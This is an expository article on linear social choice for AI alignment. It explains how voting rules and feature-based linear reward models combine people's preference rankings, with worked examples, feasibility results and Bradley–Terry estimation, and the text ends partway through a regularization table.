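# Learning rankings from feature vectors: linear utility models and the aggregation of preferences

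## Candidates, voters and the problem of one ranking for many people

A linear utility model describes each option by a list of numbers, called features, gives each feature a weight, and ranks the options by their weighted sums. Researchers usually estimate the weights by showing a person pairs of options, recording which one the person picks from each pair, and looking for weights that fit the picks. One set of weights yields only one ranking, so when the choices come from many people who disagree, some rule has to combine their rankings into one. The study of such rules, social choice theory, goes back to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in eighteenth-century France. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) joined the two subjects and coined the term *linear social choice* for the study of aggregation rules whose output ranking must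 come from a linear utility model.

### The basic objects

A candidate is an option to rank, such as a chatbot's reply, a policy or a robot's path. Its feature vector x is a list of d numbers that describes it. A weight vector θ, also d numbers long, gives how much each feature counts and in which direction. The utility of candidate c is the inner product of the two lists:

$$u_\theta(c) = \langle \theta, x_c \rangle = \theta_1 x_{c,1} + \dots + \theta_d x_{c,d}$$

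When engineers train a machine on these scores, they call the same quantity a linear reward.

A voter is any source of judgements, usually a person and often an annotator who compares outputs. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) instead treats written principles such as helpfulness or honesty as voters. In linear social choice, each voter has an unobserved weight vector and provides a ranking of the candidates from best to worst. All the voters' rankings together form the profile. A ranking is feasible if some weight vector produces it, without ties, for the given feature vectors. Rankings hold less information than utilities, because doubling all of a voter's weights doubles every utility but doesn't change the ranking.

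*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that the utility has to be linear in the chosen features, which need not be the raw attributes of the thing being ranked. A linear model can therefore represent preferences that are not linear in those attributes. For example, a reader may like replies of middling length. No single weight on length L represents this preference, but weights on two features, L and L², can. With L in hundreds of words and weights (4, −1), replies of 100, 200 and 300 words get utilities 3, 4 and 3. However, someone has to think of the right features or train a network that finds them.

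### Why features at all

In an ordinary election, the ballot lists every candidate and voters rank them, so nobody needs to predict how the electorate would have ranked someone who didn't run. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, contrast this with training language models, where the candidates are replies, of which there are infinitely many. Each evaluator compares only a few pairs, and the goal is to score any reply, including those no model has yet written.

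A comparison between two replies gives information about a third only through their features. Each comparison narrows down the weights on those features, and the same weights score every reply. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, show a limitation of adding a separate correction to each candidate's linear score. The corrections make any ranking reachable, but they exist only for candidates in the data, so a new reply is scored by the linear part alone.

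*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey, lists three ways a learned preference model must generalize: to unseen responses, to unseen prompts, and from the sampled annotators to a wider population. Features help with the first two, but they don't correct for a sample of annotators who differ from the wider population.

### Where people use these models

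The main application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to predict their choices, typically through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring a to b is the logistic function of the difference between their utilities. Engineers then train the language model to produce replies that score well. One way to build the reward model is to remove the final layer of a pretrained language model and use the vector that the remaining layers produce, called the embedding, to represent the prompt and reply. A single linear layer turns the embedding into a score. If the engineers freeze the embedding, the score is exactly a linear utility, with the last layer as the weight vector. Often they train the embedding too, so Halpern and colleagues treat the linear model as an analytically convenient special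 case.

Other work learns weights for individual users. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, learn a common set of features from many raters and then fit a separate weight vector for each new user from only a few answers. In robotics, *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) models a user's reward as a weighted sum of the features of a robot's trajectory and learns the weights from the user's choices. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) gives practical reasons for the linear form: people can interpret it, and the set of weights consistent with a user's answers stays a simple flat-sided shape that shrinks with each new answer. The same idea extends to music and images, which generative systems also embed as vectors, as *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) notes.

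### Five voters, three candidates

Suppose five voters compare three answers to the same question. The first feature measures technical detail and the second measures plain summary. Answer A has only detail, B has only a summary, and C has neither. Three voters have weights (2, 1), so they like both features and care twice as much about detail. The other two have weights (−1, 1), so they like summary and dislike detail.

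| Candidate | Features | Utility for the three voters with weights (2, 1) | Utility for the two voters with weights (−1, 1) | Borda count | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | −1 | 6 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Three voters therefore rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. The weights also determine how each voter would rank an answer that nobody has judged. A fourth answer at (2, 0), with twice A's detail, would have utility 4 for the three voters and −2 for the other two, so three voters would rank it first and two would rank it last.

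A majority comparison counts how many voters place each of two candidates above the other. A beats B by 3 to 2, A beats C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0. A candidate's Copeland score is the number of other candidates it beats. A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores 0, so the collective order is A, B, C.

The Borda count instead gives a candidate one point from each voter for every other candidate that the voter places below it. A gets two points from each of three voters and none from the others, for a total of 6. B gets one point from each of the three and two from each of the others, for a total of 7. So Borda puts B first on the same ballots. Unlike Copeland, which counts only wins, Borda takes margins into account, and B lost narrowly to A but beat C by the widest margin possible.

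### Two axioms

One way to choose between rules is to list properties, called axioms, that a good rule should satisfy on every profile. Two axioms matter most in linear social choice.

*Pareto optimality* requires that if every voter ranks a above b, the collective ranking does too. In the example, all five voters rank B above C, and so do both rules. Ge and colleagues call Pareto optimality a basic requirement that every standard voting method meets in the classical setting, where candidates have no features.

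*Pairwise majority consistency* requires a rule to output the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and is feasible. The axiom is limited to feasible rankings because a linear rule cannot output a ranking that no weight vector produces. Here A, B, C agrees with all three majorities, and it is feasible because the weights (2, 1) produce it. The axiom therefore requires A, B, C, and the Borda count violates it. Ge and colleagues proved that the usual ways of fitting a linear reward can violate both axioms, although neither looks demanding.

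People have long disagreed about whether Borda's violation is a defect. Condorcet's side holds that A should win because A is a Condorcet winner, a candidate who would defeat any other one against one. Borda's defenders have a good reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* explains using one of Condorcet's own examples. Among 81 voters, A beats both rivals in majority comparisons, but B has the higher Borda count, 109 to 101. The mathematician Donald Saari noticed that 33 of these voters fall into groups whose rankings are symmetrical among the three candidates, so their opinions plausibly cancel out. Among the other 48 voters, 28 prefer B to A and 20 prefer A to B.

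The Borda count also has a drawback, which the five-person example shows. If C is removed from the ballot, the count becomes 3 for A and 2 for B, so their order flips even though no voter has changed their mind about either. B led only because two voters had placed C between B and A. A critic would say that C is irrelevant to the choice between A and B, but a defender can answer that ranking A below an empty answer is evidence of how much those two voters dislike A. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more candidates, any rule that accepts every profile and respects unanimity must either let the order of two candidates depend on how voters rank a third or make one voter a dictator.

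### When the majority goes in a circle

Sometimes no ranking agrees with the majority on every pair. Keep the same three candidates and take three voters with weights (2, 1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −2). Their rankings are:

- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preference is therefore inconsistent even though each voter's ranking is consistent, which is called a Condorcet cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes this as one of the two main insights of Condorcet's 1785 work. Linear utilities don't prevent such cycles, since all three rankings here come from weight vectors.

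The usual scores do not separate the candidates either. Each candidate has a Borda count of 3 and a Copeland score of 1, and the average of the three weight vectors is (0, 0), which ties them all. Pairwise majority consistency applies only when a majority ranking exists, so it imposes no constraint here; Nasipuri and colleagues call it vacuous in this case. Pareto optimality imposes no constraint either, because the voters are not unanimous on any pair. Any strict order that a rule returns on this profile comes from its tie-breaking.

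### Error or difference of value

How a rule should treat the two dissenters in the five-person example depends on why they dissent. They may have made a mistake. In that case, votes are noisy measurements of a correct answer, and a good rule recovers that answer. Condorcet's jury theorem covers the case where each voter finds the correct answer with the same probability above one half and their errors are independent. The majority is then more reliable than any single voter and approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of five is right about 68% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%.

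The dissenters may instead simply dislike technical detail, in which case their preference is not an error. Asking them again would not help, because repeated questions average out random error but not a stable taste. Ge and colleagues argue that questions of AI alignment often involve legitimate differences of this kind, and that axioms are then a better guide than accuracy. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a population that splits 51% to 49% over two replies. Always giving the more popular reply leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, while choosing at random in proportion to support leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

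*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise from signal in annotators' disagreements. Noise comes from lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and administrative slips, and better procedures can reduce it. Answers that draw on personal beliefs and experience carry signal, which researchers should keep. Standard reward modelling treats all disagreement as noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, checked that assumption on two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of replies. Setting aside pairs where people had only slight preferences, they found opposed preferences in about 39% of one dataset and 24% of the other. They then read samples of these cases and coded the causes, allowing more than one per case. Verbosity was a cause in 38% and 44% of the cases, while errors in the replies were a cause in only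 14% and 24%. In one disputed pair, the replies addressed whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one in 356 words and the other in 53. The coding rests on the researchers' own judgement, and their agreement with one another was moderate (a Cohen's kappa just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect), so the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap between taste and error is wide enough to hold despite this.

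Some answers fit neither reading. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators sometimes have only a weak preference, form one on the spot because the task requires it, or answer with no preference at all. The answer alone does not show which of these happened. On that view, researchers have to ask how strong a preference, if any, lies behind each answer before they ask how to combine the answers.

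## Which rankings a weight vector can produce

A rule in linear social choice can return only a feasible ranking, meaning one that some weight vector produces, so the candidates' feature vectors limit the possible outcomes before anyone votes. Every ranking is feasible when there are few candidates and many features, but almost none are when candidates greatly outnumber features.

### Half-spaces and cones

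A weight vector θ puts candidate a above candidate b exactly when

$$\langle \theta, x_a - x_b \rangle > 0$$

A weight vector θ is a point in d-dimensional space. The points at which a and b tie form a hyperplane through the origin (a line if d = 2, a plane if d = 3), perpendicular to the difference x_a − x_b. This hyperplane separates the weight vectors that rank a above b from those that rank b above a. A full ranking fixes the side of the hyperplane for each pair of candidates, so the weight vectors that produce it fill an intersection of half-spaces. Since all the hyperplanes pass through the origin, that intersection is a cone. The ranking is feasible if the cone has an interior.

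In the earlier example, answer A had features (1, 0), B had (0, 1) and C had (0, 0). A ties with C on the line θ₁ = 0, B ties with C on θ₂ = 0, and A ties with B on θ₁ = θ₂. These three lines divide the plane into six wedges, one for each ranking of the three answers. The weights (2, 1) lie in the wedge θ₁ > θ₂ > 0, which produces the ranking A, B, C. The weights (−1, 1) lie in the wedge θ₂ > 0 > θ₁, which produces B, C, A.

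Only the direction of θ affects the ranking, because a cone contains every positive multiple of its members. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, therefore give every weight vector length 1. They also use the fact that if feature differences point in all directions equally often, two weight vectors at an angle of φ degrees order a fraction φ/180 of pairs differently. This is the fraction of tie hyperplanes that pass between the two vectors. Voters with weight vectors (2, 1) and (−1, 1), which are about 108 degrees apart, would disagree on about 60% of random pairs.

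If two weight vectors both rank a above b, so does any combination of them with positive coefficients, because a sum of positive numbers is positive. Averaging voters' weight vectors therefore never reverses a unanimous preference, but it can produce a ranking that no voter holds. The five voters' weights add up to 3 × (2, 1) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (4, 5), which ranks B, A, C. All five voters put B above C, but none of them ranks the three in that order. The result also depends on the lengths of the weight vectors, which can't be determined from the ballots. If the three voters' weights were (20, 10) instead of (2, 1), their ballots would be the same, but the sum would be (58, 32), which ranks A, B, C.

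### How many features are enough

Nasipuri and colleagues illustrate the limit on feasible rankings with three candidates described by one feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. All the feature differences are parallel, so the three tie hyperplanes coincide and only two of the six rankings, ascending and descending, are feasible. The candidate at 1 always comes second. Adding features doesn't make more rankings feasible as long as the three points stay on a line.

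If a candidate's features are a weighted average of other candidates' features, its utility is the same weighted average of their utilities, so it can't be higher than all of them or lower than all of them. *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space* (Cover, 1967) gives the example of a point inside a triangle, which no weights can rank above or below all three corners.

At the other extreme, every ranking is feasible if there are at most d + 1 candidates and they are affinely independent, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. The differences between one fixed candidate and each of the others are then linearly independent, so for any list of target utilities relative to the fixed candidate, some θ achieves them all. Hollender and Kraiczy use this fact for three candidates that are not on a line.

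One more candidate breaks the guarantee. Bennett (1956), in *Determination of the Number of Independent Parameters of a Score Matrix*, showed that any d + 2 candidates split into two groups such that no linear function of the d features ranks all of one group above all of the other. Add to A, B and C a fourth answer D at (1, 1), with both technical detail and a plain summary. The four answers form a square, and whatever the weights,

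$$u(A) + u(B) = \theta_1 + \theta_2 = u(C) + u(D)$$

So no weight vector can rank both A and B above both C and D. A reader has this preference if they want either detail or a summary, but think an answer with both is too long and an answer with neither is useless.

How much this matters for a reward model depends on how many questions one weight vector has to cover. In one experiment, Nasipuri and colleagues used embeddings of 768 numbers for 500 questions, each with four statements that people had ranked. Four candidates are far below the limit of 769, so the features barely constrain the order for a single question. But the same θ has to work for all 500 questions. Each question contributes three independent differences, so 256 questions give 768 differences for 768 weights. If those differences are linearly independent, then for any set of orders there is a θ that fits it. With more than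 256 questions, this is no longer guaranteed.

### Counting the feasible rankings

Counting hyperplanes gives a crude upper bound on the number of feasible rankings. With m candidates there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, with one hyperplane for each pair, and H hyperplanes cut d-dimensional space into at most O(H^d) pieces. Ge and colleagues therefore put the number of feasible rankings at no more than m^O(d), out of m! possible rankings.

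Cover found the exact count. He described it as the number of ways an art judge can rank n paintings by weighted averages of their attributes. If Q(m, d) is the number of feasible rankings of m candidates with d features, in general position, then

$$Q(m+1, d) = Q(m, d) + m\,Q(m, d-1)$$

with Q(m, 1) = 2 and Q(2, d) = 2 as starting values. The proof adds a new candidate to m old ones:

- The newcomer creates m new tie hyperplanes, one with each old candidate.
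- Each new hyperplane has d − 1 dimensions, and the old hyperplanes cut it into Q(m, d − 1) pieces. Each piece runs through one old cone and splits it in two.
- Two new hyperplanes never cross inside an old cone. Where the newcomer ties with both i and k, i and k also tie with each other, so the crossing lies on an old boundary. The splits therefore don't interfere, and their numbers add up.

With two features the recursion gives m(m − 1), which is also easy to see directly. Turn θ through a full circle. Each pair of candidates swaps places twice, at opposite directions, and every swap starts a new ranking. Four candidates therefore allow 12 of 24 rankings, and ten candidates allow 90 of 3,628,800, or one in 40,320. Smith (2014), in *D-dimensional orderings and Stirling numbers*, tabulates the count for more features. For ten candidates it grows as follows:

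| Number of features | Feasible rankings | Share of all rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | less than 0.0001% |
| 2 | 90 | 0.0025% |
| 3 | 1,742 | 0.05% |
| 4 | 18,990 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 128,288 | 3.5% |
| 6 | 557,640 | 15% |
| 7 | 1,575,648 | 43% |
| 8 | 2,903,040 | 80% |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 100% |

For a fixed number of features d, the number of rankings a weight vector can produce is a polynomial in m of degree 2(d − 1), so it grows more slowly than m!, the number of all possible rankings of m items. Several people found these results independently. Bennett published the recursion eleven years before Cover, and Smith rediscovered the count before learning of Cover's paper.

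The numbers in the table are maxima, reached when the candidates' positions involve no coincidences. Cover's condition, that no three points lie on a line, no four on a plane and so on, is slightly too weak to guarantee them. The square of A, B, C and D meets it but allows only 8 rankings instead of 12, because its opposite sides are parallel and so two pairs of candidates tie under the same weights. Padrol and Philippe (2021), in *Sweeps, polytopes, oriented matroids, and allowable graphs of permutations*, use the square as an example and add the missing condition, which rules out such parallels. Edelman's *Ordering points by linear functionals* treats lower bounds. In the plane, these depend on the smallest number of different slopes that the lines through m points can have, a problem that Peter Ungar solved in 1982. Ten points that are not all on one line have at least ten slopes, so they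 allow at least 20 feasible rankings.

Two sets of points can allow the same number of rankings but not the same rankings. Four points at the corners of an irregular convex quadrilateral allow 12 rankings, and any of the four can come first. A triangle's corners and a point inside it also allow 12, but the inner point is always second or third.

A linear model can produce relatively few rankings, which limits it but also lets it learn from a handful of comparisons. In the worst case, singling out one ranking among 3,628,800 takes at least 22 yes-or-no answers, but singling out one among 90 takes as few as 7.

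### Testing a single ranking

Nobody needs to list all feasible rankings to check one of them. Ge and colleagues use a linear program, a search for numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, which standard software solves efficiently. For the ranking c₁, c₂, …, c_m, the program looks for a θ such that

$$\langle \theta, x_{c_k} \rangle \ge \langle \theta, x_{c_{k+1}} \rangle + 1 \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, m-1$$

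It is enough to compare neighbours in the ranking, because if each candidate has higher utility than the next, it also has higher utility than every candidate below it. Without the margin of 1, θ = 0 would satisfy every constraint by giving all candidates the same utility. The margin excludes no feasible ranking, because multiplying θ by a positive number doesn't change the ranking. If some θ produces the ranking with a smallest gap of 0.01, then 100θ produces the same ranking with a smallest gap of 1.

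That argument works only if the weights can be arbitrarily large. Nasipuri and colleagues keep each weight between −1 and 1 in their programs, so a feasible ranking can fail the test if the margin is larger than any gap those weights can produce.

The program also accepts a partial list of comparisons, which can be enough to show that a ranking is infeasible. Ge and colleagues assume that every voter's ranking is feasible, and Nasipuri and colleagues object that nobody can test this without asking for complete rankings. Confirming the assumption does require complete rankings, but two comparisons can refute it. In the square, a voter who prefers A to C and B to D has an infeasible ranking, since the first preference requires θ₁ > 0 and the second requires θ₁ < 0. Such a voter likes technical detail when there is no summary and dislikes it when there is one.

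### A certificate of impossibility

When no weight vector exists, there is always a short proof of the fact. Take any list of required preferences "a above b". By Gordan's theorem, exactly one of the following holds:

- some θ satisfies every preference on the list strictly;
- there are numbers μ_ab ≥ 0, not all zero, for which

$$\sum \mu_{ab}\,(x_a - x_b) = 0$$

The two conditions can't both hold. If θ satisfied every preference, its inner product with the sum would be positive, but the sum is zero, so the inner product is zero. The harder part of the theorem is showing that one of the two always holds.

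Nasipuri and colleagues interpret the numbers μ_ab as a flow, with μ_ab units going from the preferred candidate a to the less preferred candidate b. A candidate's net flow is its outflow minus its inflow. They call the flow feature-balanced if the feature vectors, each multiplied by its candidate's net flow, add up to zero. A list of preferences is feasible exactly when its only feature-balanced flow is the zero flow.

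Take the order A, B, C, D in the square. Send one unit from A to C and one from B to D. The net flows are +1 for A and B and −1 for C and D, and

$$(1,0) + (0,1) - (0,0) - (1,1) = (0,0)$$

The flow is feature-balanced, so no weights produce this order. Checking the certificate takes one line of arithmetic, however hard it was to find.

We can also use flows to tell which impossibilities better features could remove. In a Condorcet cycle, one unit can flow from A to B, from B to C and back to A. Every candidate's net flow is then zero, so the flow balances and the preferences remain impossible whatever the features are. If the required preferences contain no cycle, every flow leaves at least one candidate with a nonzero net flow, and different features can stop the flow from balancing.

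### What added features allow

Linearity means the value of one feature doesn't depend on the levels of the others. In the square, technical detail adds θ₁ to the utility whether or not the answer also has a summary. Adding a third feature, equal to the product of the first two, removes this restriction. Only D has a 1 for this feature, so the four answers are affinely independent in three dimensions and therefore all 24 rankings are feasible. For example, weights of (2, 1, −4) give A, B, C and D utilities of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the order that the flow ruled out.

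Other departures from linearity enter the same way:

- **Thresholds.** A feature that equals 1 for replies over 300 words and 0 otherwise puts a fixed penalty on length beyond that point.
- **Ideal points.** Suppose a person prefers whatever lies closest to some ideal p. The squared distance is ‖x‖² − 2⟨p, x⟩ + ‖p‖², and the last term is the same for every candidate. As Cover points out, one extra feature based on ‖x‖² therefore makes the ranking linear.
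- **Polynomials.** Padrol and Philippe treat every product of features up to a chosen degree as a feature of its own. Ten features yield 65 in this way at degree two, leaving out the constant, which can't affect a ranking.

Some preferences that look nonlinear need no new feature. If accuracy and style are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the weights (11, 1) give accuracy strict priority and use style only to break ties.

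With each added independent feature, the model also rules out fewer rankings, as the table for ten candidates shows. Once all rankings of the judged candidates are feasible, the model can fit any person's ranking of them, sensible or not, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will score new candidates correctly. Features computed from the existing ones cannot separate two candidates with identical descriptions.

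### A majority ranking that no weights produce

Even if every voter's ranking is feasible, the majority's ranking may not be. Ge and colleagues prove this with seven candidates and three features. Six candidates sit at distance 1 from the origin along the axes, in the positive direction (P1, P2, P3) and the negative direction (N1, N2, N3). The seventh, M, lies between them. With one choice of the small numbers in their example, the voters' utilities are:

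| Candidate | Features | Voter with weights (1, 0.2, 0.1) | Voter with weights (0.2, 1, 0.1) | Voter with weights (0.2, 0.1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | (¼, ¼, ¼) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| P1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| P2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| P3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| N1 | (−1, 0, 0) | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| N2 | (0, −1, 0) | −0.2 | −1 | −0.1 |
| N3 | (0, 0, −1) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1 |

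Each voter has a different favourite and puts M second. M therefore beats P1, P2 and P3 by two votes to one, and beats N1, N2 and N3 unanimously. The remaining majorities are also consistent, so the full majority ranking is M, P1, P2, P3, N3, N2, N1.

No weight vector can put M first. M's utility is a quarter of the sum of the three weights, which is at most three quarters of the largest weight in absolute value. Either the P or the N candidate on that weight's axis, depending on the weight's sign, has utility equal to the full absolute value, so it always ranks above M. The flow in which M sends 3 units to P1, 2 to P2, 2 to P3 and 1 to N1 also proves this, because the features balance.

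The example also works with only four candidates. Three are at (3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0), and the fourth is at (1, 1), inside the triangle they form. Voters with weights (3, 1), (1, 3) and (−4, −5) each rank a different corner first and the inner candidate second. The inner candidate again wins every majority comparison, although no weight vector can rank it first.

In both examples, a linear rule cannot rank the compromise candidate first, even though that candidate is everyone's second choice and beats every rival head-to-head. Pairwise majority consistency therefore imposes no requirement in either example. One remedy is to add features. In the seven-candidate example, adding the squared length of the feature vector is enough. It is 3/16 for M and 1 for the others, and the weights (3, 2, 1, −10) produce the majority ranking. Another remedy is to relax the linear form, as Nasipuri and colleagues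 do by correcting individual candidates' scores.

Baharav and colleagues provide some evidence of how much it matters in practice to allow only rankings that a weight vector can produce. They compared five aggregation rules on three datasets of people's preferences, measuring whether each group of voters agreed with the results at least in proportion to its size. On the original data, voters' weights were similar and every rule did well. When the researchers selected voters to increase disagreement, Proportional Sequential Borda did best. This rule adjusts its behaviour from one batch of candidates to the next and can return rankings that no weight vector produces. The researchers credit both abilities for its lead, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the lead comes from the second alone.

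## Estimating one weight vector from comparisons

If a voter's answers are consistent, a linear program can find weights that fit all of them. Real answers often aren't. Someone who compares the same two replies twice may choose differently, and no weight vector fits both choices. Statisticians therefore treat the answers as noisy and look for the weights that make them most probable. The simplest case is a single voter, or several voters who share the same weights. Fitting one weight vector to people who disagree uses the same formulas, but the result is harder to interpret.

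### A voter with noise

In a random utility model, the voter adds a random error to each candidate's utility and picks the candidate with the higher total. Let F(s) be the probability that a candidate whose utility is higher by s still comes out ahead after the errors. Then

$$P(a \succ b) = F(\langle \theta, x_a - x_b \rangle)$$

Two error distributions are standard. Gumbel errors make F the logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which gives the Bradley–Terry model. Gaussian errors make F the Gaussian distribution function, which gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model. A candidate with a utility lead of 1 wins 73% of the time under Bradley–Terry, and 84% under Thurstone–Mosteller if the difference between the two errors has variance 1. Most of that gap comes from the scale of the utilities, since σ(1.7s) is within one percentage point of the standard Gaussian distribution function for every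 s.

The noise also makes the length of the weight vector meaningful, which it isn't in a ranking. Under Bradley–Terry, a voter with weights (2, 1) picks A over B 73% of the time, and one with weights (20, 10) does so 99.995% of the time. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) points out that doubling both the weights and the noise would change nothing, so modellers fix the noise and let the length of the weight vector vary. "Strength of preference" in these models therefore means consistency, and a person who cares a great deal but answers carelessly looks the same as a careful person who hardly cares.

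### Logistic regression on feature differences

For comparison i, let z_i be the feature vector of the candidate the voter picked minus that of the one they rejected. If the answers are independent, the logarithm of their joint probability under Bradley–Terry is

$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma(\langle \theta, z_i \rangle)$$

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the θ that makes this as large as possible. We can find it with logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, using feature differences as the inputs. Ordinary logistic regression also fits an intercept, a constant that shifts every prediction. We leave it out here because a constant added to every candidate's utility cancels when we subtract one utility from another. An intercept in this model would represent a tendency to favour whichever reply appears first.

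The gradient shows how each answer changes the weights:

$$\nabla \ell(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 - \sigma(\langle \theta, z_i \rangle)\bigr)\, z_i$$

Each comparison moves θ towards the winner's features and away from the loser's, in proportion to the probability of the opposite answer under the current weights. Suppose the only comparison is between A at (1, 0) and B at (0, 1), and the voter picks A. Then z = (1, −1). Starting from θ = (0, 0), the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so a step of size 1 moves the weights to 0.5 × (1, −1) = (0.5, −0.5). A's utility now exceeds B's by 1, and the predicted probability that the voter picks A rises to 0.73. In a second step the multiplier is only 0.27, so the weights move to about (0.77, −0.77) and the probability rises to 0.82.

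The log-likelihood is concave, so a search cannot get stuck at a merely local maximum. If the feature differences span all d dimensions, it has at most one maximum. The comparisons need not link all the candidates to one another. In an example from Li and Xu, which uses the same four points as the square of answers A, B, C and D, a voter compares A with B and C with D, and nobody compares across the two pairs. The differences (1, −1) and (1, 1) still span the plane, so the comparisons provide information about both weights, and the weights put all four candidates on one scale. Without features, putting A and C on one scale would require a chain of comparisons between them. For that case, *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) bounds the error for each pair by a quantity that depends on how well the comparisons connect the two candidates.

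### Hinge loss and full rankings

A Bradley–Terry fit always gains something from a larger lead, however large the lead already is. A ranking support vector machine is satisfied with a lead of 1. It minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + C \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\, 1 - \langle \theta, z_i \rangle)$$

Each term in the sum is a hinge loss, which is zero if the winner leads by at least 1 and otherwise equals the shortfall. Ge and colleagues require the same margin of 1 when they test whether a ranking is feasible, but the support vector machine allows violations and penalizes them, with C setting the weight of the penalty. For the single comparison of A and B, any C of at least 0.5 yields (0.5, −0.5), the shortest weight vector that gives the winner a lead of 1.

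The hinge loss ignores how much more often the voter chose one option than the other. Suppose a voter compares the same two replies 100 times and picks the first reply 51 times. Bradley–Terry sets that reply's lead to ln(51/49) = 0.04. If the voter picks it 90 times, the lead is ln 9 = 2.2. Leaving aside the term for the length of θ, the hinge loss gives a lead of exactly 1 in both cases. Utilities fitted with the hinge loss can therefore be used to order candidates but not to calculate odds.

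Annotators sometimes rank several replies at once. The Plackett–Luce model describes this as a series of choices, in which the voter picks the best of all the candidates, then the best of those remaining, and so on:

$$P(c_1 \succ \dots \succ c_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{u(c_k)}}{e^{u(c_k)} + \dots + e^{u(c_K)}}$$

With two candidates, this model reduces to Bradley–Terry. For a voter with weights (2, 1), answers A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0, so the order A, B, C has probability 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49.

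A common shortcut is to split each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fit them as separate comparisons, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human feedback. But the pairs in a ranking aren't independent. If they were independent, the ranking A, B, C would have probability 0.47, and 13% of the probability would go to circular answers, which no ranking can contain. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that fitting the pairs and fitting the full likelihood both converge to the true weights if the voter follows Plackett–Luce, and that the full likelihood has the smaller variance in large samples. Their error bound for finite samples is worse for the full likelihood and grows with K, which they think comes from a loose proof.

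### Perfect consistency leaves no finite estimate

If we continue the gradient steps for A and B, the probability of the observed answer rises to 0.82, then 0.87, but never reaches 1. The weights (100, −100) fit better than (10, −10), and (1000, −1000) fit better still, so the likelihood has no maximum.

The same thing happens whenever some weight vector agrees with all the answers. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024) give the exact condition in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*. If the feature differences span all d dimensions, a finite estimate exists precisely when no nonzero θ satisfies ⟨θ, z_i⟩ ≥ 0 for every i. The condition is necessary because, if such a θ exists, no comparison's probability falls below one half at tθ as t grows, so the log-likelihood stays bounded below along this path. The log-likelihood is strictly concave, and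 a strictly concave function with a maximum falls without limit in every direction, so the log-likelihood has no maximum.

Linear social choice assumes that each voter's ranking is feasible, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to one voter's comparisons has no finite solution. Ge and colleagues handle this by accepting any ranking whose weight vectors can bring the loss arbitrarily close to its infimum. For a single voter, the only such ranking is the voter's own.

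With noisy answers, contradictions eventually appear and the estimate becomes finite. Cover showed in 1965 that this typically takes about 2d comparisons if a voter answers by tossing a coin and the features are in general position. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) extends the result to answers that depend on Gaussian features. When the number of comparisons and the number of features are both large, the probability of a finite estimate jumps from near 0 to near 1 at a threshold that depends on how strongly the features influence the answers. Chardon and colleagues found that the number of comparisons needed is, up to constants, B(d + log(1/δ)), where B is the length of the true weight vector (or e, if that is larger) and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The number grows with B because voters with longer weight vectors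 are more decisive and contradict themselves less often.

Li and Xu measured this with questions from a survey in which university employees compared flights by price, emissions, departure airport and whether the flight was non-stop. The model had 24 weights because the importance of each feature could vary with the traveller. They simulated answers from a fitted Bradley–Terry model and chose informative questions. With 24 to 48 answers, a finite estimate almost never existed. With about 192 answers, one nearly always existed, but its average error was still well above the theoretical minimum.

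The usual remedy is regularization, which subtracts a penalty such as (λ/2)‖θ‖² from the log-likelihood. A maximum then always exists, since very long weight vectors cost more than they gain. For the single comparison of A and B, the result depends on λ as follows:

| Penalty λ | Estimated weights | Predicted probability of picking A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.34, −0.34) | 0.66 |
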